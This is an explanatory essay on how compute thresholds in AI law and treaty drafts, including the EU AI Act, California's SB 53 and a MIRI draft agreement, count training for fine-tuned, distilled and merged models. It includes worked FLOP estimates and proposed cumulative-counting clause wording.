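# Fine-tuned, distilled and merged models under the compute thresholds of AI treaties

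## What training-compute thresholds count and how one model is made from another

A compute threshold is a number in a law or treaty that classifies AI models by how much arithmetic was used to train them. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and a developer can add up the operations this takes to get the model's training compute. Exceeding the threshold triggers a duty to notify a regulator, monitoring by inspectors, or a ban.

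The first training-compute threshold took effect in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a US law journal. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. By then the European Union had written a threshold into its AI Act, and California followed in 2025. People drafting treaties on advanced AI have also adopted compute thresholds, but they have to decide what to count, because many models are made from earlier ones. Developers train an existing model further, teach a small model to imitate a large one, or blend several together, and a threshold that applies to a single training run can miss the resulting model.

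### Why drafters count arithmetic

A main argument for using compute is that a developer can estimate the total before training starts, because it has already settled the size of the model, the quantity of data and the number of chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, suggests that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that a model will cross a threshold. After training, an outsider can check the declared total against chip logs and cloud providers' records, without access to the model's inner workings. The unit is also the same for every company, although there is no standard method of counting yet. And because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms.

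Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, considered risk estimates, capability tests and the number of users, which are all closer than compute to what a regulator cares about. But nobody can test a model before it exists or count its users before its release. Heim and Koessler concluded that compute works best as a first filter for choosing which models to test, with the test results then determining which safeguards the developer needs. A treaty that bans training above a compute threshold relies on compute more heavily than that. Heim and Koessler do accept precautionary measures triggered by compute alone, provided regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

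Compute thresholds are useful only if training compute is connected with ability. The evidence for this connection comes from scaling laws, the measured relationship between training compute and a model's error in predicting text (its "loss"). Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which larger training runs go with lower loss. Individual skills improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, a compute total gives a treaty drafter a rough idea of a model's general ability and a poor idea of any particular dangerous skill.

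The link between compute and capability has also weakened over time. The same article cites estimates that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP achieves what took 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP three years earlier, so a fixed threshold exempts steadily more capable models. Training done after the initial large run, called pre-training, weakens the link further. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, and developers have since come to rely heavily on other methods.

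In December 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released its record of pre-training loss, a measure that later reinforcement learning does not affect, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this figure includes post-training and called it bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. The company's largest models may still exceed 10^26 FLOP, since the claim covers only "most" models, as someone noted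 in a reply in the same thread. Still, treaty drafters can no longer assume that they can identify a frontier model by its compute total.

### Estimating the total

For the type of network behind today's language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights), and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. The model performs about two, a multiplication and an addition, to process the token. Passing the error back through the network and working out how to change each parameter takes about four more. Running a model without training it requires only the first two, so the compute is 2ND.

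Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

An inspector can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the training time and the share of peak speed the chips achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the middle of the 20–60% range that Erben and colleagues give as typical, those chips would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If a developer declared that total but had run the same chips for only a week, the declaration would not match the hardware. Across 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference is tolerable when legal thresholds are a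 factor of ten apart, but less so for a model just below a threshold.

### The figures in law and in drafts

Existing thresholds span four orders of magnitude. The lowest come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement, written as a pact between the United States and China that other countries could join. MIRI's *Summary* lists three figures and sets a lower ceiling for post-training than for training in general.

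| FLOP | Where the figure appears | What follows above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft agreement | Reporting, approval and monitoring of the run | Proposal |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft agreement | Ban on post-training | Proposal |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft agreement | Ban on any training | Proposal |
| 10^23 | European Commission guidelines | An indication that a model is "general-purpose" | Guidance on a law in force |
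| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, with safety duties | Law |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Transparency and incident-reporting duties | Law |

Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU's threshold, below California's, and 38 times over the threshold at which the MIRI draft would prohibit training altogether. The thresholds differ because the instruments have different purposes. A disclosure law can still serve its purpose if it misses a few models, whereas MIRI wants a ceiling low enough to prevent the training of superintelligence without restricting most household and personal use. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the first of them GPT-4.

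Experts disagree on whether the thresholds should rise or fall. Erben and colleagues advised the EU in 2025 to raise its figure to 10^26, because 10^25 would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on statements by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish. A draft US bill attributed to Anthropic uses the lower figure, and the investor David Sacks objected that it would eventually cover much smaller startups, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported. The two recommendations serve different aims, and a treaty needs to state which one its threshold is for. A threshold meant to cover the ten or twenty most advanced models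 should rise as developers spend more. One meant to cover every model above a fixed level of ability should fall as algorithms improve.

No binding international agreement had set a training-compute threshold by the autumn of 2026. The EU AI Act binds 27 countries, but it is EU legislation rather than an international agreement. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, contains no compute figure. In September, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged that the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, were unlikely to reach a sweeping agreement to slow AI but had some chance of cooperating more narrowly on the most dangerous risks. Two weeks later, Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, was still arguing over how the United States could get China to accept a deal on the pace of development. Anyone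 who drafts a treaty threshold today therefore works from domestic law and unsigned proposals.

### How developers make one model from another

Pre-training is the first large training run, in which a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text and acquires its general abilities. It has usually taken far more compute than any other step. Pre-training Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The later steps are called post-training.

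Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, often examples of good answers or documents from a specialist field. Heim and Koessler estimate that it usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest share they knew of for a general-purpose model was 14%. Erben and colleagues arrived at a similar share for Llama 3.1, based on about 144 million examples of 1,000 tokens each, which come to 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Some forms of fine-tuning take far less compute. When the research institute AllenAI tuned its Tülu 405B model on pairs of better and worse answers, the step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

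In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Roughly 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went to post-training of this kind, a share that Erben and colleagues say they would not have predicted a year earlier. The compute total depends heavily on whether it includes generating the attempts as well as learning from them. For AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that taught itself by playing, generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from it about 10^11, so a rule that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

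Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The compute required varies, but the formulas above can be used to estimate it. Suppose a student with 8 billion parameters is trained on 100 billion tokens, and a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B computes its probabilities for each one. Training the student takes 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, and computing the teacher's probabilities takes 8.1 × 10^22. The total is about 0.2% of the compute used to pre-train the teacher.

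Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them. Almost all the compute behind a merged model was used to train the original models. Averaging two models of 405 billion parameters takes one addition and one multiplication per weight, or 8 × 10^11 FLOP, which an H100 at peak speed can do in less than a thousandth of a second.

Enlargement uses the weights of a finished model to build a bigger one. A developer may add layers, or turn several copies into the "experts" of a network that uses only some of its parts for each token. The new model then needs further training, and the compute required depends on how much training it gets. Doubling the size of a 70-billion-parameter model and training all of it on another trillion tokens would take 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

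### Two runs below the line

Suppose a treaty requires notification of any training run above 10^25 FLOP. One company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and publishes the weights. A second company downloads them and trains the model on another 10 trillion tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither company has to notify anyone, because each run is below the threshold, even though the model's training took 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP in total. If one company had trained the same model on all 25 trillion tokens in a single run, the treaty would have required notification.

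Adding the runs together, as the EU's cumulative wording does in principle, solves this case but not a more common one, in which the second company fine-tunes the model with 1% of the original compute. The total is then 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, still well below the threshold. But Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Taken at face value, those multiples would make the fine-tuned model as capable as one trained from scratch on between 3 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimates come from the best techniques on particular tasks, so most fine-tuned models will gain far less, but they show that total training compute can be a poor guide to ability even when it is added up correctly.

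### Avoidance and ordinary engineering

A developer could split one planned run into several to stay below a threshold. Another might stop a run, look at the results, change the data and continue, which is a routine part of training. The two can look identical on paper. Fine-tuning and distillation can also look like evasion when the developer's aim is to save money or serve a special use. For example, a hospital supplier might fine-tune a public model on medical notes, or a laboratory might distil its largest model so that customers can afford to use it. A per-run threshold may still fail to cover the resulting models.

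The limited evidence suggests that such gaps come mainly from ordinary engineering. Erben and colleagues report that merging parallel branches of a training run is standard at some companies. They considered whether developers might hide compute by assembling a model from many separately trained parts, and found no sign that this would become common or save any compute. They warn, however, that every legal definition rewards designs that meet its wording but defeat its purpose. Their evidence dates from 2025, when few developers had much to gain from staying below a compute threshold. A treaty that banned training outright would make that incentive considerably stronger.

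Efficiency gains are also ordinary engineering. Heim and Koessler describe them as gradual technical progress rather than active circumvention, and Anthropic's models below the 10^26 threshold fit that description. Such gains can still have serious legal effects. McCandlish said that regulation had not covered an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it relied on the 10^26 threshold alone.

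US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they must treat several smaller ones as a single transaction if they know that the same person made them on the same day, whatever the reason. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is a separate offence, and prosecutors must prove that purpose. A treaty could likewise base coverage on facts such as compute and lineage (the record of which models a model came from) and consider intent only for penalties. Inspectors could then decide whether a model is covered without establishing intent, and a company that merely fine-tunes would not be treated as a suspect from the start.

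A company that modifies someone else's model often doesn't know how much compute the original developer used, since the large laboratories mostly keep those totals secret for competitive reasons. If a treaty tells the company to add its own compute to the developer's, someone has to give it the developer's total.

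## Define the unit and add up split training runs

A treaty has to define what a compute total covers before anyone can report one. A drafter can apply the threshold to a single training run, to all the training one developer does on a model, or to a lineage, which includes training by every successive owner of the weights. In the earlier example, one company trained a model with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a second company downloaded it and added 4.2 × 10^24. The table applies a threshold of 10^25 FLOP under each definition, both to that model and to the same model if one company had done both runs.

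| Unit | One company does both runs | Two unrelated companies do one run each |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Largest run 6.3 × 10^24: not covered | Largest run 6.3 × 10^24: not covered |
| Model, counted per developer | 1.05 × 10^25: covered | 6.3 × 10^24 and 4.2 × 10^24: not covered |
| Lineage | 1.05 × 10^25: covered | 1.05 × 10^25: covered |

The training run is the easiest unit to check. It has a start date, a site and a set of chips, so inspectors can approve it beforehand. Counting per developer requires a company's own records, sometimes covering several years. Counting by lineage requires records from companies that may never have dealt with each other. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn that precise figures for openly available models are often impossible to find. They also suggest that policymakers might regulate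 developers or "model families", since two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning, but they leave the details open.

### The unit in the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of the MIRI draft with notes on each article. Article II(5) defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" through gradient-based or other learning methods. The definition expressly covers pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play, so a developer can't escape it by choosing an unusual method. However, it doesn't establish when one run ends and the next begins, so it's unclear whether a developer that stops for a week, changes the data and carries on has done one run or two.

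Points 6 and 7 distinguish pre-training from post-training in the usual way, with one exception. All training on an AI that existed before the agreement took effect counts as post-training, even if the developer is resuming the original pre-training. Scher and colleagues want a lower ceiling for this training because, as of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and many of them had public weights. They think governments can't stop people from using those models but can stop large modifications.

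Points 8 to 10 set the draft's three thresholds, and Article IV applies each of them to a run. It bans "any training run" above 10^24 FLOP and "any post-training run" above 10^23 FLOP. A party must report any run above 10^22 FLOP to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert organisation, before the run starts. The report includes the training code, the data and a FLOP estimate, and US and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. Article IV(3) allows training below 10^22 FLOP without oversight or approval.

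The notes differ from Article IV in two places. One note describes the thresholds as limits on the total operations used to train an AI, but the article limits each run. Another explains that the 10^23 ceiling is meant for models that predate the agreement, but the article applies it to the post-training of every model. The first difference leaves a gap, while the second only makes the text stricter than its drafters intended.

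### Twelve updates to an old model

Suppose a legal publisher takes a public model that predates the agreement and trains it once a month on new court decisions, using 9 × 10^21 FLOP each time. After a year the publisher has used:

12 × (9 × 10^21) = 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

A single post-training run of that size would be illegal. But each update is below 10^22 FLOP, so the publisher doesn't have to report any of them and has no reason to suspect a problem. The total is about a third of the 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP estimated earlier for fine-tuning Llama 3.1, so a year of updates would not turn an old model into a frontier one. However, the draft doesn't limit the number of runs, and a hundred such updates would total 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

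Developers can also split a training run above the monitoring line, though the results are less serious. A developer could pre-train a new model with 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP and post-train it with 9 × 10^22. Each run is within its own ceiling, but the total of 1.04 × 10^24 exceeds the limit for a single run. In this case inspectors see both runs and can refuse the second, although Article IV does not require them to add the two together.

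Article I obliges each party not to develop superintelligence, and not to permit activities that materially advance toward it "as described in this Agreement". That phrase refers to the numerical limits. It is therefore hard to argue that an update Article IV(3) allows without oversight is a prohibited advance toward superintelligence, unless other evidence shows that the publisher had that aim.

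Article II(2)(a) presumes that a developer is trying to build superintelligence if the Technical Body has not explicitly authorised the development and the development violates the limits in Article IV. The publisher has no authorisation, because it never needed one, but it hasn't violated any limit, so the presumption doesn't apply. The presumption would help to establish a developer's aim only after a violation had been shown by other means.

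A government could still argue that twelve planned updates form one "computational process". Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states read a treaty's words in their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of its purpose. Both the draft's purpose and its notes favour adding up the compute used in all twelve. The definition also includes iterative self-play and large hyperparameter searches, which consist of many smaller rounds of training. The other side would cite Article IV(3), which permits small runs without qualification. The agreement is drafted on the assumption that its parties don't trust each other, so it would be better to settle the wording before the United States and China sign.

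The parties could also change the text later. The Technical Body proposes changes to technical definitions, and its director can change a FLOP threshold immediately, for thirty days, if delay would pose a security risk. But a lower threshold would shrink the gap without closing it. If the monitoring threshold were 10^21 FLOP, the publisher would have to report its updates, but a company that made 120 updates of 9 × 10^20 FLOP each would reach the same total without reporting any of them.

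Scher and colleagues anticipated splitting when they wrote the hardware rules. Article V requires parties to keep every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared, monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough connections, or work on the same tasks over a network. Article V(3) forbids parties from breaking up, hiding or reassigning chips to evade the requirement or to take a cluster outside the definition. Article IV has no equivalent rule for training runs.

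The hardware rules do slow down unmonitored training. According to the notes, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, which assumes nearly full speed. At the 40% utilisation used earlier, they would need about 18 days. The publisher's twelve updates would therefore take such a cluster between 11 and 28 weeks. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cautions that spreading training over many sites weakens rules based on cluster size.

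### The EU's cumulative count

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the count to all activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Splitting a run therefore doesn't change the total as long as one company does all the work.

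To add up a model's training, a regulator has to know when a model begins and when it becomes a different one. Under paragraph 23 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins at the start of the large pre-training run. Small experimental runs before that are not part of the model's life. Everything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, belongs to the same model, even after it goes on sale. The Commission chose this broad concept because developers distil, compress and merge models as they go, which makes it difficult to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

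The guidelines go further than the recital, which covers only activities before deployment. A developer that first crosses 10^25 through an update to a released model might argue that the recital excludes the update. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. A treaty drafter can avoid the problem by stating in the article itself that training after release counts toward the threshold.

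Under Annex A.1 of the guidelines, providers should generally count toward the total all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The annex then gives specific cases.

| Counted | Need not be counted |
|---|---|
| All compute that directly contributes to updating the weights | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer throws away | Purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks) |
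| Training the weights that a developer merges or averages into the model | Research that helps only through lessons people learn, including failed data experiments |
| Training any existing weights that the developer builds in, for example as a starting point | Training the parent model used in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

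The Commission notes that the right-hand list may change as technology evolves. This full count applies to the 10^25 threshold. For models without systemic risk, "training compute" covers only the operations that directly contribute to updating the weights, so a provider may need two totals for the same model.

A worked example shows how much the data rules matter. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model of 70 billion parameters with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It then has a model of 405 billion parameters write 5 trillion tokens of practice material, keeps the best tenth and trains the smaller model on it. Using 2ND for running a model and 6ND for training one:

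- Pre-training: 6.3 × 10^24
- Writing the material: 2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) ≈ 4.1 × 10^24
- Training on the best tenth: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^11) = 2.1 × 10^23
- Total: about 1.06 × 10^25

The developer has to notify the Commission, and most of the added compute went into text that it threw away. If it counted only the text it kept, the total would be 6.9 × 10^24. If it published the material, the exemption for public synthetic data would seem to reduce the total to 6.5 × 10^24, although the model would be the same. The Commission's reason for the exemption is that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That makes sense for text of unknown origin, but it is a poor reason to ignore text that the developer generated itself.

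Casper and colleagues propose a narrower exemption, which would cover free, open resources from other organisations. They suggest that regulators might still count whatever the same developer released shortly before starting work on the new model, for example within six months. They would also count some of what Annex A.1 leaves out, including the training of a distillation teacher and of versions that the developer tried and rejected. They aim to measure the compute used by a whole project, so that a developer gains nothing by moving compute into an exempt activity. The drawback is that a wasteful project would have a higher total than an efficient one that produced the same model. For a ban based on capability, asking what contributed to the finished model, as the Commission does, seems more relevant.

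Providers may estimate the total by any method they judge accurate to within 30%. A provider that declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25. A notification law can tolerate this uncertainty, but a treaty with a ban should specify whether the threshold applies to the best estimate or to the top of the range. It also needs a rule for counting operations at different numerical precisions. The EU counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The MIRI draft uses the actual count or its equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so the same run could have a higher total under the draft than under EU law.

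The timing of the EU rule would also need to change for a ban, because notice two weeks after a model crosses the threshold would come too late to prevent it. Under the EU rule, providers estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run, monitor it throughout the model's life, and notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will.

The European Commission may amend or withdraw the guidelines, but its website still listed the July 2025 documents in late August 2026. The EU amended the AI Act itself in 2026, but *EU AI Act News* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes no changes to the 10^25 rule. Enforcement began that August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August.

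### Two American definitions

California's SB 53 applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by dividing its own work into stages, although the statute gives no figure for what counts as "material".

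California places the duties on "frontier developers", which are companies that have themselves used, or intend to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. If two unrelated companies each put 6 × 10^25 FLOP into the same model, the model appears to be over the threshold, but neither company is. A treaty that adopted California's definition of a model would therefore have to assign the duties differently to cover such models.

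Executive Order 14110 required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that the order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. A developer that trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and later fine-tuned it with another 3 × 10^25 could not have known whether it had to report. The question was still open when President Trump revoked the order.

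Pistillo and Villalobos considered adding the word "cumulative", as in the EU, but worried that it would bring in every small adjustment. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Pistillo and Villalobos instead proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". The phrase "in the aggregate" covers fine-tuning that is split into several rounds. If a developer starts with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and adds three rounds of 6% each, the additions come to 18%, so they count and bring the model's total to 1.06 × 10^26. A single round of 12% would also take the model just past 10^26, but the developer could ignore it because it is below 15%.

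A percentage works less well when the compute ceiling is low. For Llama 3.1 405B, 15% of the original compute is 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 57 times the amount at which the MIRI draft bans post-training. A treaty like the MIRI draft would need to define the exemption for small changes as a fixed amount of compute, and apply that limit to the total of all changes to a model.

### Affiliates, partners and states

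If a treaty counts compute per developer, its drafters have to decide which companies count as one developer. Many laws use common control as the test. SB 53, for example, treats companies as affiliates if one controls the other, directly or through intermediaries, or if the same person controls both. It applies this test to revenue, so a developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous year. A treaty could apply the same test to compute, so that a parent company would have to add up the runs of all its subsidiaries.

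Common control doesn't cover two independent companies that agree to build a model together. Casper and colleagues define a developer as the entity that creates the model, which can include several legal entities in formal partnership. This is meant to stop partners from avoiding a threshold by having one publicly release a half-finished model for another to finish. The definition depends on a contract between the companies. If the second company only downloads the first one's model, Casper and colleagues would exempt the earlier compute, partly because it is hard to trace and partly because anyone could have used the same free model.

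That exemption makes sense for a law aimed at what companies own and spend. It fits a capability limit less well, because the finished model has had 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP of training no matter who paid for the first part. The EU treats a second company separately, mainly through a rule based on one third of the original compute, but under Annex A.1 a provider also counts the training compute behind any existing weights it builds into its model. If the second company qualifies as a provider, the first company's 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP would apparently count toward its total, so the EU's per-developer rule already takes some account of a model's lineage.

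Common control is a poor test between states because a government can direct several laboratories without owning any of them. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by making each party responsible for every entity in its jurisdiction. But if a developer trains a model partly in one country and partly in another, each government sees only its own share, and the Technical Body learns only of runs above 10^22. A treaty that adds up runs therefore needs a shared register of models that have used part of their compute allowance, and it has to count training in countries outside the treaty.

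Cloud companies already record much of the necessary information, because they bill by chip-hours, but nobody combines their records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that each company's records cover only its own chips and that chips owned by developers are left out, so a customer can spread its work over several providers or jurisdictions. Ansari discusses a proposal for each provider to track a customer's accumulated chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Adding up the figures across providers would still require coordination. Neither the EU nor the United States under the old executive order created an independent way to check what developers reported.

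*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting" for this purpose. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. If the cumulative limit is low, the register has to be almost complete. The 16,384 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1 can perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. To rule out 10^23 FLOP of undeclared post-training over that year, inspectors would have to account for all but about one part in 2,000 of the chips' work. Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of verification to be difficult, and most of the methods they discuss need years of development.

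### What bank reporting offers a drafter

Lawyers use the term "structuring" for splitting cash deposits to avoid a report. US law addresses this with the aggregation rule and the separate offence described earlier. A treaty could borrow from both, but training differs from banking in ways that affect each of them.

A time window is less suited to training compute than to bank transactions. Banks add up one business day's transactions because the report concerns a movement of money, but training accumulates in the weights, and an update from two years ago still contributes to what the model can do. A one-month window would count at most two of the legal publisher's updates, and a rolling twelve-month window would let the publisher start again each year with a model that had kept everything it learned. A window is more useful for limiting an exemption, as in the six-month proposal for a developer's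 own open releases.

The banking rule also depends on knowing who the customer is. A training rule can use common control for this purpose, but that is largely unnecessary if compute is counted by lineage, because the earlier compute stays with the model whoever owns it. Control then matters mainly for deciding who must file the report and who pays a penalty.

Proving purpose has been difficult even in national courts. In *Ratzlaf v. United States*, a man with a casino debt of $160,000 went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors hadn't proved that he knew splitting the payments was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors still have to show that a defendant meant to avoid the report. Treaty inspectors would have a harder task because they couldn't compel testimony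 from a foreign government, and because developers can usually give a good engineering reason for stopping and restarting a run.

A rebuttable presumption would avoid some of this. The treaty could treat successive runs on the same weights as one run unless the developer shows why they should count separately. EU law works similarly for models above 10^25 FLOP. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk but must supply the evidence. A purpose test could remain as a backstop against unforeseen schemes, much as Article V(3) of the MIRI draft forbids breaking up clusters to evade the rules.

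### Wording for a cumulative limit

A clause that closes the gap in the MIRI draft could be short:

*Before a training run begins, the developer adds the planned operations to all operations already used to train the model and any earlier model from which its weights derive, wherever and by whomever that training was done. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the rules for that threshold apply to the planned run. For post-training of a model that existed when the Agreement entered into force, the count starts at zero on that date.*

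Under this wording, the legal publisher's first update is still free of oversight. The second takes the count to 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, so the publisher must report it and obtain approval. After eleven updates the count is 9.9 × 10^22, and the twelfth would be illegal. The last sentence of the clause also means the publisher doesn't need to find out how much compute the original developer used. That sentence keeps the MIRI draft's small allowance for further training of old models and applies it to the total.

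The clause adds up compute along a line of descent and ignores sibling models. If a hundred companies each fine-tune the same public model, each counts only its own compute plus the compute already used to make that model. Counting across siblings would soon give absurd totals. At 5 × 10^20 FLOP each, the compute for one tuning step of Tülu 405B, the 80,000 Llama variants would together reach 4 × 10^25 FLOP, though no single model had received more than a tiny part of that. Merging joins separate lines, so it needs its own rule against counting a shared ancestor twice. The clause also leaves out the training of a distillation teacher, because the student's weights don't derive from the teacher's.

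The main burden falls on people who make small changes to a model that many others have already changed. After twenty steps of 5 × 10^20 FLOP, the next person to fine-tune the model would cross the monitoring threshold, perhaps without knowing about the earlier steps. The treaty could let that person rely on a published figure from the register unless they had reason to think it was wrong. Exempting every run below a certain size would be simpler, but a developer could then avoid the threshold by splitting its training into runs below that size.

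## Set the point at which a modified model counts as new

A cumulative clause counts every operation behind a model, which burdens people who make only small changes. Drafters can avoid this by setting a modification threshold, the amount of added compute at which a modified model counts as new or its modifier takes on a developer's duties. The European Union already uses such a threshold, and American lawmakers and researchers have proposed others.

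### The EU's one-third rule

The preamble to the EU AI Act recognises that people may modify or fine-tune a model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when this happens. Section 3.2 of the European Commission's guidelines addresses the question for "downstream modifiers", who are separate from the original provider and do not act on its behalf. ("Provider" is the Act's term for whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market.) A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

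Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so its threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 36 times the estimated compute Meta used to fine-tune the model. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach one third of the original training compute and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

If a modifier can't reasonably be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a fixed amount:

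- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, one third of 10^25, if the original is a general-purpose model with systemic risk
- 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, one third of 10^23, if it is any other general-purpose model

The true threshold is usually higher than these figures, because most models in each class took more than 10^25 or 10^23 FLOP. A modifier that doesn't know the original model's compute can therefore rarely add more than one that does, and can sometimes add much less. If the original took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier that knows this can add 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, while one that can't find out or estimate it can add only a fiftieth as much.

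The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Under the formula C = 6ND, the number of parameters cancels out when the modifier trains the whole model, so the threshold depends on the ratio of new to original training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so a modifier would reach the one-third threshold after training it on another 5.2 trillion. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data would also reach it after 5.2 trillion tokens, although the modification would take only 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A modification of this size also involves enough new data to justify the Act's copyright and disclosure duties.

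### What a new provider has to do

For most models, the new duties cover only the modification. The modifier must document its changes, apply a copyright policy to the data it added, and publish a summary of that data. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The AI Act exempts providers of free, open-source models from the documentation and representative requirements, but not from the copyright duties. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

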